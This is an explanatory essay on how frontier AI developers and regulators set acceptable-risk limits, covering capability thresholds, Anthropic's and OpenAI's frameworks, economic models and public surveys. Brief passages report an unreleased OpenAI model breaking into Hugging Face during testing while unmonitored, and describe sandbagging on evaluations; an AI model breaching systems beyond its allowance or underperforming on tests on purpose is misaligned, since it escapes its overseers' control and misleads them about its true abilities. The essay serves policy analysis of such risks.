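The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) describes its members' methods. According to the forum, frontier AI frameworks are best suited to risks that an AI model makes worse than existing tools do, that could cause severe, large-scale harm, and that could either strike too quickly to stop or be irreversible. There must also be a credible, even if unlikely, path to the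 harm.

To find these paths, members might start with a disaster, such as a cyberattack that causes a financial crisis, and ask how a model could contribute to it. Or they might start with an ability and ask what an attacker could do with it. They consult specialists, commission forecasts and run exercises in which participants act out an attack. Every member's framework covers at least two of three areas: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks, and AI systems acting autonomously in dangerous ways.

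The forum describes two kinds of threshold that companies apply in sequence. A company first asks whether a model has an ability that could enable extreme harm. If so, the company asks whether the model is safe enough to release or train further with safeguards in place. The first question is purely about capability, but the second requires a judgement about residual risk, which companies have mostly expressed in words. The forum quotes Amazon as asking whether safeguards "appropriately mitigate the risks" and Microsoft as asking whether they "effectively reduce potential harms". Companies also differ on whether to measure risk against a fixed date or against what other models already make possible.

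Some frameworks also set conditions for halting development. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found such conditions in the policies of eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

The forum gives several reasons why its members don't use numbers as nuclear engineers do. Engineers can often draw on records of how frequently components fail, whereas numerical estimates of AI risk often rest on expert opinion. A general-purpose model also has many uses, unlike a reactor, which has one clearly defined use. Developers must also plan for abilities that no model has yet and for people who deliberately misuse them.

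A company that bases decisions on measurable abilities may give less attention to dangers it cannot easily test for. In 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from the abilities it tracks to a list for further research. It noted that fissile material is very hard to obtain, which bears on how large the danger is. It also noted that nobody can fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, but this only explains why OpenAI would struggle to measure the danger.

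Tests can also underestimate a model. In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during testing. Constantin reports that monitoring was not running on the model, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, attributed to the company having underestimated its abilities. A safeguard triggered by a threshold will be late whenever testers fail to notice that a model has crossed the threshold. OpenAI has since required new monitoring in all reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for models at least as capable as a model called Sol. The monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, but the company no longer has to detect a particular dangerous ability before it starts monitoring.

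A model might also deliberately perform badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI lists this as a research topic and proposes either finding test methods that overcome it or assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true ability.

### The tolerance inside a capability threshold

A simple case shows how the unstated tolerance in a capability threshold can change while the threshold stays the same. Suppose that the danger is a biological attack. The expected number of attacks in a year is

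A = U × t × b × h

where U is the number of users, t is the share of them who try to use the model to build a weapon, b is the share of those attempts that get past the safeguards, and h is the chance that someone who gets past them goes on to carry out an attack.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has crossed the company's threshold for biology and has 10 million users. Each year, one user in 10 million tries to build a biological weapon. The safeguards stop 99% of attempts, and anyone who gets past them has a 1% chance of succeeding. If the model gains a billion users and these rates stay the same, the expected number of successful attempts rises from one in 10,000 years to one in 100 years.

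| | 10 million users | 1 billion users |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 1 | 100 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards | 0.01 | 1 |
| Expected attacks a year | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| Approximate chance of an attack in a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The risk has risen a hundredfold, but the model's test scores, the capability threshold and the share of attempts the safeguards stop (99%) are unchanged. If the company had considered a risk of 1 in 10,000 acceptable, its safeguards would now need to stop 99.99% of attempts to stay at that level.

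The increase could be smaller in practice. People who want to build a weapon might seek out a powerful model early, so the next 990 million users might include proportionally fewer of them. It could also be larger, for example if the first users were mostly businesses whose identities the company had checked. In either case, the capability test would not detect the change.

The company could still detect the increase in risk when reviewing the safeguards. OpenAI requires a new assessment when a significant change in how people can use a model means the previous reports no longer reasonably apply. Its examples include releasing the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so that others can run it themselves. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not include growth in the number of users. A reviewer who did consider the extra users would have no stated limit for judging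 whether the safeguards "sufficiently" minimised a risk that had grown a hundredfold.

A threshold also implies a tolerance for models that fall just short of it. Suppose another model gives an attacker a 0.5% chance of success instead of 1%. This is below the threshold, so the company releases the model to 10 million users without these safeguards. With one attempt a year, the annual chance of a successful attack is 1 in 200, which is fifty times the chance with the stronger model and its safeguards.

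Capability thresholds can still be useful, but a company has to set them with users, attackers and safeguards in mind, and review them as circumstances change.

### Using a risk limit to set the threshold

Koessler and colleagues propose a numerical risk limit, but they give several arguments against letting it decide releases directly. Their main argument is that AI risk is extremely hard to estimate. AI is also a general-purpose technology that can be used for good or harm. For example, a model that helps chemists discover medicines may also help a poisoner find toxins. Finally, a fixed limit gives companies an incentive to produce low risk estimates.

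Choosing the number also requires difficult value judgements about how far benefits can justify harm, how much weight to give the cost of safeguards, and how cautious to be when all these quantities are uncertain. This last argument is a weaker reason to prefer capability thresholds, because a company makes the same trade-offs when it chooses where to set one, and outsiders may find them harder to see.

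Koessler and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a company first defines how much risk it would accept. It then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to harm, and uses it to set the capability threshold, the level of ability at which the estimated risk would exceed the limit without safeguards. The company also works out which safeguards would bring the risk back under the limit. When it later decides whether to release a model, it relies mainly on capability tests.

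In the example above, a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year would mean that an unprotected model with 10 million users could give each attacker at most a 0.01% chance of success. The company's threshold was between 0.5% and 1%, at least fifty times too high. With a billion users, the maximum would fall to 1 in a million. The company would therefore have to lower its threshold or require safeguards for every model with some relevant ability.

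No test can directly measure a one-in-a-million chance that someone will succeed in an attack. Experts would have to judge which test scores correspond to that level of risk, and they might be badly wrong. A capability threshold set this way still depends on a risk estimate, but a company can make that estimate once, before it has a finished model to sell, and ask outsiders to examine its assumptions. Staff can then apply the threshold to several models without forecasting terrorism again each time.

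Koessler and colleagues add that the risk limit should help determine the capability threshold but not be the only factor. They would also allow companies to consider a risk estimate directly when deciding on a release, as long as it was one consideration among several, and would give the estimates more weight as they became more reliable. US nuclear regulators already use their safety goals indirectly, to help judge whether power plants in general need new safety requirements.

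The company can also allow for error by leaving a margin of safety. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, recommends such margins. It advises companies and governments to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds, since the data are limited and AI is advancing quickly. If a company thinks its risk estimates could be ten times too low, for example, and its limit is 1 in 10,000, it could act once the estimate reaches 1 in 100,000. It could also strengthen its safeguards at a test score somewhat below the level experts consider dangerous, in case users get more out of the model than testers did.

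### What "severe" and "sufficiently" leave open

Critics object that the wording of these frameworks leaves too much to the company's discretion. Even the meaning of "severe" varies between OpenAI's own documents. Its 2025 framework uses the term for thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its 2026 companion document uses a definition that includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI acknowledges that the definitions may differ, since it wrote the second document to satisfy particular laws. But a company that sets its own definition also decides which disasters its main safety framework covers.

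The word "sufficiently" gives the company even more freedom, since two executives could sign the same framework with very different limits in mind. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical 2025 commentary, called the new version clearly better than the old one but criticized its sections on safeguards because they generally did not give a level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment".

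Defenders of the current wording can reply that false precision would be worse. Suppose a company announces that the risk from its model is 1 in 20,000, below its limit of 1 in 10,000, but the estimate could be wrong by a factor of a thousand. The public may believe the company has shown the model to be safe. Reviewers may spend their time arguing over small changes to the calculation and overlook a kind of attack that it leaves out. A company that describes its decision as a judgement is at least open about how it decided.

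This is a good argument against publishing a single estimate as if it were exact, but a weaker one against stating a limit. A company can say that it would accept no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster and also admit that its best estimate ranges from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Outsiders would then know that the company could not show it was within its limit, and they could ask why it was going ahead.

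Companies could also publish numbers that do not depend on forecasting attacks, such as the minimum effectiveness they require of each safeguard. OpenAI already requires staff to set these minimums but does not promise to publish them. In the example with a billion users, the difference between a minimum of 99% and one of 99.99% would matter a great deal, and expert testers could at least try to check whether the safeguards met the minimum.

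## The case for weighing risk against benefits and competitors

A developer that keeps to a fixed risk limit must sometimes stop while its competitors continue with equally dangerous models. Anthropic's promise to do this ended in February 2026, when it published the third version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It now considers whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and what other developers are doing.

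### Why a lone pause could make things worse

The public faces the combined risk from all developers, so one company's limit protects people only if it lowers the total. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) argues that it might not. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others went ahead without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for.

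Suppose five developers have equal numbers of users and together impose a 1.5% chance of a catastrophe each year. The most careful one contributes 0.1 percentage points and the other four contribute 0.35 each. If a strict risk limit leads the careful developer to stop and its users spread evenly among the others, each of the four gains a quarter more users. If their risk grows in proportion, the total annual risk to the public rises to 1.75%.

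This result assumes that when users switch to a competitor, the risk moves with them. That is plausible for terrorists looking for help with a weapon, but much less so for an AI system that escapes control during training, before it has any customers. The result also assumes that competitors would not slow down after the careful company left. If they were hurrying to keep up with it, its departure might make each of them less dangerous.

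Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives a further reason for staying in the race in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company leads others to copy its safety practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. He admits that this works better for a company in the lead and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is therefore drawing its competitors into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. Mowshowitz believes that even the best practices are inadequate, in which case improving them would not justify speeding up the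 race to superintelligence.

### The promise Anthropic gave up

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". It set capability thresholds and matched them with required safeguards, but never put a number on "acceptable". For example, before training or deploying a model that could dramatically accelerate AI research, Anthropic would need at least enough security to stop a state from stealing the model's weights.

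The promise was weaker than it looked because a footnote contained an escape clause. Williams and Freund trace the clause's history in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis published by the research organisation GovAI. The first version of the policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second allowed it to do so if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that it would then press the US government to regulate.

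Anthropic's old and new policies both make some safeguards depend on what competitors do. Under the old policy, Anthropic started with demanding safeguards and could lower them if others did not match them, whereas it now starts with weaker safeguards and promises stronger ones only if others adopt them or if it has a clear lead. It has kept its existing protections, including filters that block dangerous requests about biological and chemical weapons. But security against theft by states, which the old policy required at higher thresholds, is now a recommendation for the whole industry.

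Williams and Freund report that, besides competition, a second justification for the change was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold. Crossing one could oblige the company to pay for very expensive safeguards or to pause. Koessler and colleagues had warned that a fixed limit on risk could distort estimates in the same way.

### How Anthropic decides under version 3.4

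Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its public models and some that it uses only internally. For each way a model could cause a catastrophe, staff analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards, without subtracting the risk that competitors' models would have caused anyway. They also discuss whether the company has crossed the thresholds in its recommendations for the industry and whether it meets the standard for each. For most thresholds, the standard is "a strong argument" that the catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

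Next, staff assess the overall level of risk. Anthropic then explains whether it believes the benefits to the world justify that risk, and if so why. This is the main decision, and the policy sets no limit on how much risk the benefits can justify.

Anthropic must meet extra requirements if it concludes that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry but wants to go ahead partly because its own marginal risk is low. It must compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its assessment, and describe any benefits of continuing. It must also report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

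The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, normally make the final decision and then inform the board. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in a decision to go ahead, the Risk Report needs explicit approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate group of trustees that helps choose the board. This extra check is sensible because a company under commercial pressure may find it easy to believe that its competitors would do the same harm anyway. However, the check applies only if somebody at the company first decides that marginal risk played a "major" role.

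Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if its marginal risk is small. Without such a promise, a company could say that its model added little danger and never mention that the industry as a whole was very dangerous.

An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour affects what Anthropic must do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as models that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

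| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make such an argument | To delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
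| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which it could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close competitor with weak safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, considers this the most likely situation and presumes that Anthropic would go ahead if it thought its own safeguards were sufficiently better. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing" even in situations the appendix does not cover, but does not promise to pause.

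The promise to match careful competitors can also leave safeguards weak. If two companies each promise to adopt strong safeguards once the other has them, both can keep their promises indefinitely with weak safeguards, because neither has to move first. Each company also needs to know what the other is doing, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

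### OpenAI's competitor clause

OpenAI's 2025 framework works more like Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI starts with its full safeguards and may lower them if another developer releases or develops a model with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

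Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The last condition is intended to prevent a race to the bottom, but it is a weak restraint if the other developer is very careless. If that developer stops 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could meet the condition by stopping 20%, even if it had previously stopped 99%. The main restraint would then have to be the condition on overall risk, and OpenAI does not define a "meaningful" increase.

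OpenAI also takes competitors into account in its ordinary decisions. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. A reviewer could therefore give some weight to marginal risk even if no one invokes the clause.

### Five developers that all pass

A limit on each developer's marginal risk can allow far more total risk than the limit suggests. Suppose now that the five developers are equally careful and together still impose a 1.5% yearly risk, or 0.3 percentage points each. If one stops, some of the people who would have misused its model give up, but most move to the other four. The total falls only to 1.4%, so each developer's marginal risk is just 0.1 percentage points.

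Each developer's marginal risk is therefore 0.1 percentage points. If each has a marginal limit of 0.2 points, all five are within it, and each can truthfully say that stopping on its own would make little difference. Yet if all five stopped, the whole 1.5% risk would disappear. Their marginal risks add up to only 0.5 points, so two-thirds of the total risk does not count against any developer's limit.

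The limit is also easier to meet in a crowded industry. If only one of the five companies existed and it imposed a 0.8% yearly risk, all of that risk would be marginal, and the company would exceed the limit fourfold. If four similar companies then joined it, the public would face almost twice the risk, but the first company would meet the limit.

Marginal risk is still relevant when a company is deciding whether to stop alone, because it measures how much that would reduce risk. It cannot show that the total risk is acceptable, or that the five companies should not all stop together. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk analysis obscures this distinction by referring to "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Each company can call the other four's risk unavoidable, although the five could avoid all of it by stopping together.

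A company that counts only the extra harm from its model, beyond what competitors' models would cause, should count benefits the same way. If terrorists would switch to another model, most medical researchers would too. If competitors' models are nearly as good, the company's model may add few cures. Much of the remaining case for continuing would then rest on benefits that competitors would not provide, such as the safety improvements Anthropic claims it can bring about across the industry.

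### Deriving an acceptable risk from the benefits

Anthropic's policy does not include a method for deciding when benefits justify a risk. Economists do this by estimating how much income people would give up to avoid a small chance of death, and then working out how much risk they would accept for a given increase in income.

Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, applies this approach to the risk that AI causes human extinction. The model and figures below come from his working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). In his simplest model, AI makes consumption grow at a rate g but also carries a probability δ of killing everyone for each year that people use it. After T years, each person's consumption has risen from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). A planner who cares about everyone's well-being chooses T to maximise

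expected welfare = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where N is the population, ρ is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, and u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consumption c. Being dead counts as zero. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever.

N and ρ turn out not to affect the choice. The planner should keep using AI as long as

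δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra well-being from a little more consumption, and v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts v at about 6 for the United States today, because Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year.

Jones assumes that AI would produce 10% growth, which is five times the long-run American rate. If the yearly extinction risk is 1%, another year of AI is worthwhile because it brings a gain of 10% and costs the equivalent of 6% of a year's consumption. If the risk is 2%, the cost is 12%, and the planner should never start using AI. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

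As people grow richer, they lose more by dying and gain less from extra money. At a 1% risk, the planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on the curvature of utility, which Jones calls γ. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being when γ is 1, and less than the one before when γ is higher.

| γ | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Extinction risk accepted |
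|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

The large drop between the first two rows occurs because well-being has a ceiling when γ is above 1. When γ is 2, the ceiling is 7 on a scale where well-being today is 6. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, so it cannot justify a large chance of losing everything.

In a second model, society faces a single decision about whether to adopt AI, with a one-off chance of extinction. The planner should adopt it if the risk is below

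δ* = 1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI if humanity survives)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. Jones considers AI that raises growth to 10% and AI that makes everyone infinitely rich immediately. He also considers what happens if AI halves the death rate, which would double life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The highest acceptable risks are:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and longer lives |
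|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Longer lives raise the acceptable risk so much because their value is not capped in the way the value of wealth is. They are also the same kind of good that extinction would take away. Giving more weight to future generations makes the results even more sensitive to whether AI lengthens lives. In one such case, with infinite wealth and γ at 3, the acceptable risk is 0.9% if AI does not lengthen lives and 91% if it does.

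Even the 1.9% in the second table is about 20,000 times the yearly individual risk of 1 in a million that many regulators allow. The comparison is rough because Jones's risk is taken only once, but the figures differ mainly because he assumes enormous benefits. A developer that wanted to justify a particular risk could probably find assumptions that did so. Jones's results are more useful for showing which disagreements matter than for deciding whether society should stop AI, and he does not offer them as an answer to that question. A developer that claimed its benefits outweighed its risks could at least state its own assumptions about growth, life expectancy and the value of wealth.

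He also lists two important omissions from his model. Its planner treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, though many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk of it. The model also leaves out the option of waiting while researchers make AI safer.

A company that compares releasing a model only with never releasing it could correctly find that the benefits outweigh the risks and still be wrong to release it now, because waiting might be better. With γ at 2 and 10% growth, a 4% extinction risk is below the limit of 4.9%, so adopting AI now is better than never adopting it. By the same formulas, waiting five years would be even better if the delay cut the risk to less than about 3.4%.

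The results also depend on whose preferences the planner uses. Jones told SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, that AI entrepreneurs may be more willing to take these gambles than the average person. Most of the people who would be harmed have no say in a company's decision, which is one reason to involve governments and the public.

### What critics say about the new policy

Mowshowitz says that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that its promise to pause was binding, even though the promise had an escape clause, and that it failed to correct that impression. They can see why some people might now trust Anthropic's other commitments less.

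Williams and Freund nevertheless defend the change. In their view, Anthropic had three options if it could not make a model safe enough. It could pause and fall behind, drop the promise and explain why, or keep the promise on paper and use the escape clause, which would tempt it to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They prefer dropping the promise, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They also value the new Risk Reports, which cover internal models and explain the company's reasons for going ahead.

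But as Williams and Freund point out, a pause might also have pushed governments to act, because a company that gives up revenue shows that it takes the danger seriously. They doubt that a report admitting to unacceptable risk while defending a release would have the same effect. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own promises without offering as much transparency in return.

Mowshowitz mainly objects that, under the new text, Anthropic promises a good argument and then judges for itself whether the argument is good. Nothing in the policy automatically blocks a release. Williams and Freund similarly criticize the reliance on self-reporting, since Anthropic must obtain an outside review only in narrow circumstances. Version 3.4 lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request a review at other times, but the reviewers cannot stop a release.

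Anthropic accepts part of this criticism. It acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good risk assessment, and it thinks third parties should ultimately decide whether a developer's arguments are adequate. Williams and Freund reply that, by Anthropic's own logic, it should campaign harder for regulation. They also suggest promises it could keep regardless of what its competitors do, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain capability.

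The collective action problem is a reason not to promise an unconditional pause, but Anthropic could still state a limit on risk, report that its models exceed it, and explain why it is continuing anyway. Doing so would make it no more likely to fall behind competitors, and the public would know how far the industry was from a level of risk that one of its leading companies considered safe. The industry recommendations partly serve this purpose, but the terms "strong argument" and "significantly" are as open to interpretation as OpenAI's "sufficiently".

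Recent events also suggest that companies can exercise some caution on their own. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, which OpenAI said hurt its competitive position. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. The difference roughly indicates how much more caution he thinks is practical when competitors must follow the same rule.

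Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate and thinks companies need to stop altogether. Amodei's reply to such demands is that a halt would be neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because he believes it can be built safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that powerful AI could not be built safely. This is a promise to stop at some level of risk, but only Anthropic would know what that level was.

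## The case for a limit set by governments and the public

If Anthropic published the level of risk at which it would stop, outsiders could argue about the number, but Anthropic would still have chosen it. Some people think no developer should make this choice. Most of the people who would die in a catastrophe are not the developer's customers, staff or shareholders, and they never agreed to the risk.

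One argument for a public limit is that AI developers expose people to risks they have not agreed to. A surgeon can offer an operation with a 1% risk of death because the patient can refuse it, but a farmer cannot refuse the risk that a stranger on another continent will use an AI model to start a pandemic. The farmer may also benefit from the model, perhaps through a new medicine, but nobody asked the farmer whether that benefit was worth the risk. On this view, the developer does wrong even if it has weighed the risks and benefits perfectly, just as someone who takes a car without asking does wrong even if they leave a fair price for it.

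Societies usually decide through law how much risk to accept. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, compare this decision to setting a speed limit, which implicitly accepts some road deaths in return for faster travel. Drivers and pedestrians don't individually consent to the limit, but voters can replace the people who set it.

Some developers partly agree. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) urges governments to prepare for AI capabilities "too consequential to remain subject to unilateral private decision-making or control".

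### The losses a company leaves out

A company also has a financial reason to choose too loose a limit. Suppose its models carry a 0.1% chance each year of a catastrophe that costs the world $100 trillion, somewhat less than a year of global output. The expected cost to society is $100 billion a year. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 billion a year, and it counts only 1% of the cost to society.

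A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion a year to society but only $500 million to the company. If it cost $5 billion a year, the company would lose $4.5 billion a year by adopting it, even though the benefit to society would be ten times the cost.

The company also does not receive all the benefits of its models, which reduces its incentive to take risks. Suppose the models are worth $60 billion a year to the world, of which the company keeps $6 billion as profit, and the losses are $100 billion a year, of which the company bears $1 billion. Society then loses $40 billion a year on balance, while the company gains $5 billion. Their interests would align only if the company's share of the benefits were as small as its share of the losses.

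For a start-up worth $10 billion with an equally dangerous model, the expected loss would be just $10 million a year. Many executives surely care about other people, but each has only an ordinary person's stake in avoiding a catastrophe and a much larger stake than most people in the company's success.

Stricter liability can't close the gap, since the company has nothing more to lose. Compulsory insurance would help with smaller disasters, but no insurer could pay for this one. Some proposals would widen the gap, such as Illinois bill SB 3444, which Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI was backing. The bill would shield frontier developers from liability for 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. Where the shield applied, the $1 billion a year in the example would fall to whatever the company lost in reputation and sales. Anthropic opposed the bill. When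 it endorsed a California law in 2025, it warned that without legal duties, developers could face growing incentives to cut back on safety.

### What risks people accept

An outside authority would still have to pick a level of risk, and researchers have tried for decades to find out what levels people accept. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr inferred this from Americans' behavior by comparing deaths per hour of exposure to activities such as skiing, driving, flying and using electricity with estimates of what each activity was worth to people. He concluded that the public would accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones, and that acceptable risk rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

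The risk of an AI catastrophe would be involuntary for nearly everyone. By Starr's ratio, someone who accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of death from a sport might accept only a 1 in a million chance from somebody else's AI model. British nuclear regulators used a much smaller ratio, limiting the public's risk to a tenth of workers' risk.

Starr assumed that people approve of the risks they live with, but people may not know about those risks or may have no alternative. Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978). They asked 76 participants from the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, to judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. For each one, participants could call the present risk acceptable, or state how many times safer the activity or technology would have to be, or how many times riskier it could become,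 to be at an acceptable level.

The participants thought most of the existing risks were too high. The risks they perceived had little relation to the benefits, but the levels they called acceptable rose with the benefits. The sample was small and unrepresentative, so the numbers are weak evidence about Americans in general. The result still matters for AI because regulators often derive limits from dangers that people already face, as American and British nuclear regulators did. If people consider many of those dangers too high, limits derived this way will be too loose.

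A recent Australian survey asked about AI catastrophe itself. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports the answers of 933 people. Of these, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. People who hear no cost attached to a higher standard have little reason to turn it down, so the questions with a trade-off are more informative:

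| Trade-off | Result |
|---|---|
| Accept a 1% risk of catastrophe in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer | Half would not |
| Delay advanced AI by 10 years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% | 80% in favour |
| Delay it by 50 years | A majority in favour |

The respondents were much more cautious than the planner in Jones's economic model, who might accept a 29% risk for faster growth and longer lives. But their answers still allow far more risk than aviation standards do. If half refused a 1% risk, up to half were willing to take it. That risk is 10,000 times the 1 in a million a year that many regulators allow for an individual. Apparently, the same people can want AI to be as safe as flying and still accept a far larger danger once they hear of a large enough reward.

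In his title, Noetel likens expert estimates of AI risk to five Dreamliner crashes a day. With about 330 people on each aircraft, those crashes would kill about 600,000 people a year, 4,000 times the 150 or so who die in commercial flights. The comparison needs care because the crashes would be a steady and certain loss, whereas the experts are estimating a small chance of an enormous one. Choosing the slope of an F–N line means deciding whether the two are equally bad, which is an ethical question.

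American polls have asked who should be in charge rather than how much risk is acceptable. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels. Respondents preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. Given a choice between mandatory standards and a ban on models more powerful than today's, 66% chose standards and 21% chose the ban, but 63% chose the ban when the alternative was no regulation. A majority supported federal oversight in all eight questions about it, though support ranged from 59% to 78% depending on the wording.

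Much of the public seems willing to accept some risk from AI in return for its benefits. In a survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 49.5% of Americans disagreed with the idea that creating AI would be wrong no matter how great its benefits.

These polls are decent evidence that people want someone other than the companies to decide, but they give little support for any particular number, since hardly anyone has a settled view on whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues note that regulators can consult the public when setting a limit. A consultation that gave people time to hear the arguments would help more with choosing a number than another poll would.

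### What current law requires

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring a risk tolerance. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the Future of Life Institute's comparison of company safety frameworks, Measure 4.1 requires signatories to set clear, measurable thresholds of acceptable risk for each "systemic risk", the code's term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models. They must also explain how the thresholds guide their decisions, justify the approach, and add safety margins in case their estimates are wrong or a safeguard fails.

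The company chooses both the threshold and the margin, but it has to defend its choice as safe, so the requirement is still stronger than NIST's. A regulator who thinks a limit of 1 in 100 is absurd can at least object to the company's reasoning.

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in 2025. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, it requires the largest developers to disclose their safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

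That definition sets a threshold for severity but not for probability. It determines which dangers a company must write about, but the company still decides whether a 1 in 100 or a 1 in 100,000 chance of such an incident is acceptable. The drafters left this open on purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, explains that policymakers may entrench bad rules if they act early and may leave people exposed to harm if they wait. The law is supposed to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies design their own risk management and disclose the reasoning behind it, and the government checks their claims.

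New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois follow the same approach. An earlier version of RAISE would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", but a court or regulator would still have had to decide what was unreasonable. California and New York require companies to describe how they manage risk, and the EU code requires them to state a limit, but none of the three specifies what level of risk is acceptable.

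### Anthropic's draft bill

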